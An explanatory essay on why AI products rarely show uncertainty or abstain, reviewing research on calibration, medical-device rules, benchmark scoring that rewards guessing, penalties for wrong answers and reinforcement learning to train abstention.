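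Compression can weaken uncertainty estimates, but moderate compression often harms calibration and thresholds more than it harms the ranking of predictions by uncertainty. Recalibrating the model and resetting its thresholds take little compute, so a compressed model may be badly calibrated more because nobody checked it than because the budget was too small.

### What the rules demand

If regulators required products to detect unfamiliar inputs, a developer could not leave the detector out to save money. Medical-device rules seem to give developers considerable discretion. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analysing plaque in heart arteries, finds that regulatory frameworks agree on principles but not on how much evidence a device needs. Developers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing product, which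 does not establish a clinical benefit. Reporting standards are voluntary, and average compliance with one of them was 63%.

The FDA's categories also affect what a product displays. As McNamara and colleagues explain, a product that marks possible lesions counts as a detection device, but adding a numerical or categorical score makes it a detection and diagnosis device. A confidence value beside each mark might count as such a score.

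*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes an ensemble that monitors an AI system for detecting bleeding in the brain and assesses its reliability on each scan. The latest FDA guidance emphasises managing AI tools throughout their working life, but the paper finds few guidelines on warning doctors in real time when a model is less sure than usual. Hospitals monitor such tools mainly by comparing past outputs with radiologists' labels, which happens too late to help the patients concerned.

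*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) examines how uncertainty estimation fits with the EU's AI Act. One difficulty it raises is that ensembles and repeated passes need extra compute, though single-pass methods do not.

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes something close to an OOD detector for medical images. The tool would compare each patient's image with a device's training and testing data before the doctor uses the device. If the image were an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, seek a second check, or give the device's output less weight. The institute prefers this to outside certification, which it considers expensive and too general to show whether a device suits a particular patient. But the tool would be voluntary, so a manufacturer or hospital short of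 money could still do without it.

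## Is compute the reason, or are incentives?

Few AI products seem to warn users about answers that may be wrong, but the evidence on missing, removed and weakened uncertainty estimates doesn't show why. Checking answers may cost too much, or users may dislike the warnings. Developers may be aiming for high scores on tests that reward guessing. Language models may be unable to represent their own ignorance. Or the company that would pay for a check may not be the one harmed by a mistake. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, since cheaper chips, for example, wouldn't change how tests score guesses.

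### Too expensive and unwelcome

In a September 2025 article that Live Science republished from The Conversation, Wei Xing argues that compute is the reason. According to Xing, a language model has to evaluate several possible answers to estimate its uncertainty, which would greatly raise the running costs of a service with millions of queries a day. Falling energy costs and better chips wouldn't remove the difference, because they make guessing cheaper too. Xing expects the extra compute to be worth paying for in medical diagnosis, financial trading and supply chains, where mistakes are expensive, but not in consumer chatbots.

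This argument is strong for methods that sample repeatedly. Based on Cao and colleagues' timings, a chatbot that used semantic entropy on every query would need roughly four times the computing capacity. The argument is much weaker for token probabilities or a stated percentage, which add very little compute. Developers also accept large increases in compute when these raise accuracy, as with reasoning models.

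In a second argument, Xing predicts that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. The 30% figure is Xing's own, though readers could easily take it for OpenAI's finding because the article calls it "a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis". That paper, OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives no such abstention rate in its main text. Its closest number comes from a hypothetical example in which 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, and a model that has completed only its first stage of training gets at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. That is an error rate for one kind of fact, and it doesn't show how often a finished chatbot should decline to answer.

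There is also little evidence for the prediction that users would leave. Xing, who works on an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, reports that people engage less with the project's displays when measurements are flagged as uncertain. The article gives no figures, and a pollution display is very different from a chatbot. Users might well prefer confident answers, but how many would leave probably depends on whether the chatbot withholds mostly wrong answers or mostly right ones.

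### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero. A developer who selects models by their scores will end up favouring those that guess, even without intending to.

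The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" still scores zero, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive when:

p > L / (1 + L)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The 2025 paper gives the correct formula but misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.

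Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to the test, and no single level of caution is best for every test. They also want this change made to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. Special tests for hallucinations (plausible false statements) already exist, but a model that does well on them by abstaining will still lose points on the mainstream tests.

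They examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards to see how common the problem is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score only 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors would score 5 or 6. The sample is small, but it includes some of the tests that developers quote most often when they release a model.

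### The 2026 version

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in Nature in April 2026. It corrects the penalty to 3 and adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table compares two OpenAI models.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
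| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from declining to answer more often.

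The pressure to guess has limits. In the same figures, GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions and so scored below an older model, but OpenAI still released it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

A second experiment comes close to separating incentives from compute. Kalai and colleagues had each of four frontier models answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if the model judged that they agreed, and abstained otherwise. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers.

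| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It requires at least twice the compute, and it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it even if it needed no extra compute. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. The experiment shows which choice each scoring rule favours, but not that any developer has rejected such a check for this reason.

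Test scores also can't fully explain why developers leave out uncertainty estimates. The scoring rule gives them a reason to avoid abstention, but no reason to hide a model's confidence, because displaying a percentage beside an answer doesn't change the answer or its accuracy score.

### Can a language model represent ignorance?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns which words tend to occur together and has no separate access to facts. When its training text on a topic is sparse, it produces whatever continues the text most smoothly. A low token probability then means that a phrase is unusual, and the model has no internal state for not knowing. It can learn to write "I don't know", but only as another word pattern that appears when a prompt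 resembles its training examples. On this view, better scoring might reduce guessing but could never remove its cause.

Their evidence is a program called the Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's answers against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. They also report that without the program, the model still gave false answers, even after prompting or fine-tuning that allowed it to abstain.

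The Licensing Oracle's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because a checker with access to the right answers would block false ones whether they came from the architecture, poor incentives or anything else. The method also works only where someone has built a reliable database, and many people ask chatbots questions that no database covers.

Part of the mathematics in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper might seem to support the rebuttal. They prove that a model trained only to predict text must make some errors, even if the text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound is roughly:

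error rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities for text depart from the frequencies in its training data. Ordinary text prediction keeps δ small, which forces errors on rare facts. But later training can make the model say "I don't know" more often than its training text would suggest. That increases δ, and the bound no longer forces any errors. To show that errors are avoidable, the paper describes a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

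Direct measurements also count against the claim that models have no internal sign of ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers calculated:

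margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model gives the answering token a higher probability than the abstaining one. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811 across models and datasets, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. In one example it was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one.

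The researchers traced the decision to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers shifted the decision towards answering, and those in later layers shifted it back, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier that read these components' activations chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. It also worked on question sets it had not been trained on. In these cases, the model contained useful information about whether to answer that was not fully reflected in its output.

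The wording of an unanswerable question, or a missing passage, can show that it has no answer, so in one respect these questions are easier for a model to recognise than its own mistakes. The architectural argument is more persuasive for errors that a model makes with high confidence. In Yax and colleagues' tests, training helped models detect such errors only on questions similar to the training questions. This resembles Ackermann and Emanuilov's description of abstention as a learned pattern. The result is a reason to expect some confident errors under any scoring rule, but it doesn't show that incentives have no effect.

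### Stating the penalty in the prompt

If models learned to guess from scoring rules, announcing a different rule might not stop them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, November 2025) tested this on 11 frontier models with school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. The prompt allowed the models to abstain and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

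The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Larger penalties made almost no difference. With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong would score −910, while one that abstained every time would score zero. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

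Other experiments have found larger effects. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that rewarding abstention had much more effect than raising the penalty for wrong answers. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, and told it how many points each outcome was worth. When the model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it would have been wrong.

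| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Share of given answers that were wrong | Share of all errors avoided by abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | 28.5% | 77.6% |

A model that chose whether to answer by calculating its expected score would answer only when more than 99% sure if the penalty were 100, and would never answer if abstaining earned 40 points. The penalty barely changed GPT-5 mini's behavior, and with the 40-point reward it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. It seems to have responded to the encouragement to abstain, not to the point values.

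Simply allowing models to abstain also had a large but erratic effect. When Zong and colleagues asked plain questions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of them, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29%, and 22% of those answers were wrong. The same instruction made a Llama model with 8 billion weights decline almost every question. With the team's full prompt, which asked for a confidence level, stated the rewards and added principles such as truthfulness, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

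These prompts add little compute, so compute can't explain why a chatbot never abstains. But a developer couldn't rely on one sentence to produce the right amount of caution in every model. The difference from the 11-model experiment may come partly from the questions, since abstaining is less often appropriate on maths problems that a model mostly answers correctly than on questions about obscure people.

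### Training models to abstain

Training can change this behaviour more reliably. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of a model with 4 billion weights on hard competition maths and tested each copy on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last three columns of the table show the score per 100 questions under different penalties, calculated from their results.

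| Penalty in training (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Each copy scored best under the penalty it had trained with, as the incentive explanation predicts. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that rewards can't produce useful abstention. The share of right answers among those given also rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, so the copies weren't abstaining at random.

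The table is also relevant to Xing's prediction about users. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on only about 6% of problems and avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer it lost. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34%, close to Xing's figure, and lost about three right answers for each wrong one it avoided. If other subjects resemble maths in this respect, a consumer chatbot could avoid many of its errors while declining far fewer than 30% of questions.

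*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off on medical exam questions. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. When the reward for abstaining is 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward only if confidence is above 65%. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion weights.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
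|---|---|---|---|
| Original, must answer | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Original, may abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with 0.3 for abstention | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Training cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also cut right answers by nearly a third. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by several percentage points.

The best reward for abstaining also depends on the model. The same reward of 0.3 taught a smaller model with 2 billion weights to abstain on every question. On open-ended maths problems, it almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward and didn't produce any. Showing it examples of abstention before reinforcement learning solved this. Wrong answers then fell from about 50% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

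One product may also serve users with very different stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained copies. For now, a developer may have to choose one level of caution for everyone or maintain several models.

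Maintaining several models does not have to take much more compute per query. The researchers gave each problem to the most cautious of their five copies first, and passed it to the next most cautious only if that copy abstained. This method answered 90.0% of the maths problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for a vote among 16 answers from the copy trained without a penalty.

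### When someone else bears the error

A developer can have good tests and cheap uncertainty signals and still lack a reason to use them. The break-even condition for a signal includes the full loss from an error, but the developer may bear only a small part of that loss. Suppose a check costs the developer $0.20 per 100 queries and prevents one error that would cost a user $1. The check is worth five times its price to the developer and user together. But if the error would cost the developer only $0.05 in future business, the developer would be spending $0.20 to save $0.05.

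Abstention makes the imbalance worse. A user notices at once when a chatbot declines to answer and may switch to a competitor. A confident mistake may go unnoticed for months, and the user may never connect the harm with the chatbot. The developer then bears most of the losses from caution but few of those from error, even if the uncertainty signal takes no extra compute.

This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments on penalties or training tests it. Xing's distinction between consumer chatbots and business systems fits it, but also fits the simpler explanation that businesses face larger losses. Separating the two would require comparing customers who lose the same amount from wrong answers but have different rules about who pays for the losses. If liability matters, a developer that had to compensate customers would set the same model to abstain more often on the same type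 of question than a developer that didn't.

### What cheap signals should change

Some useful signals now take almost no compute, so the compute and incentive explanations lead to different predictions about what developers will do. If compute was the main obstacle, developers should start using these signals but still avoid ensembles and repeated sampling. Lin and colleagues report a preference for verbalized confidence and activation probes in deployed agents, which fits this prediction. But compute can't explain why some developers withhold token probabilities from their commercial interfaces.

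If test scores are the main obstacle, uncertainty signals that take little compute will not be enough to make models abstain more. Abstention should increase after leaderboards begin to subtract points for errors, starting in the subjects those leaderboards cover. A large increase without any change in scoring would suggest that developers were responding to something else, such as customer complaints.

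If users' preferences matter most, we should expect companies to keep hiding doubt in consumer products, even if measuring it takes little compute, and to show it in professional products built on the same models. A chatbot company could test this by giving randomly chosen users a version that abstains on about 6% of questions and comparing their retention with other users' after several months. It would also need to record how many errors each group acted on, because users who stay with the more confident version may not know how its mistakes have harmed them.
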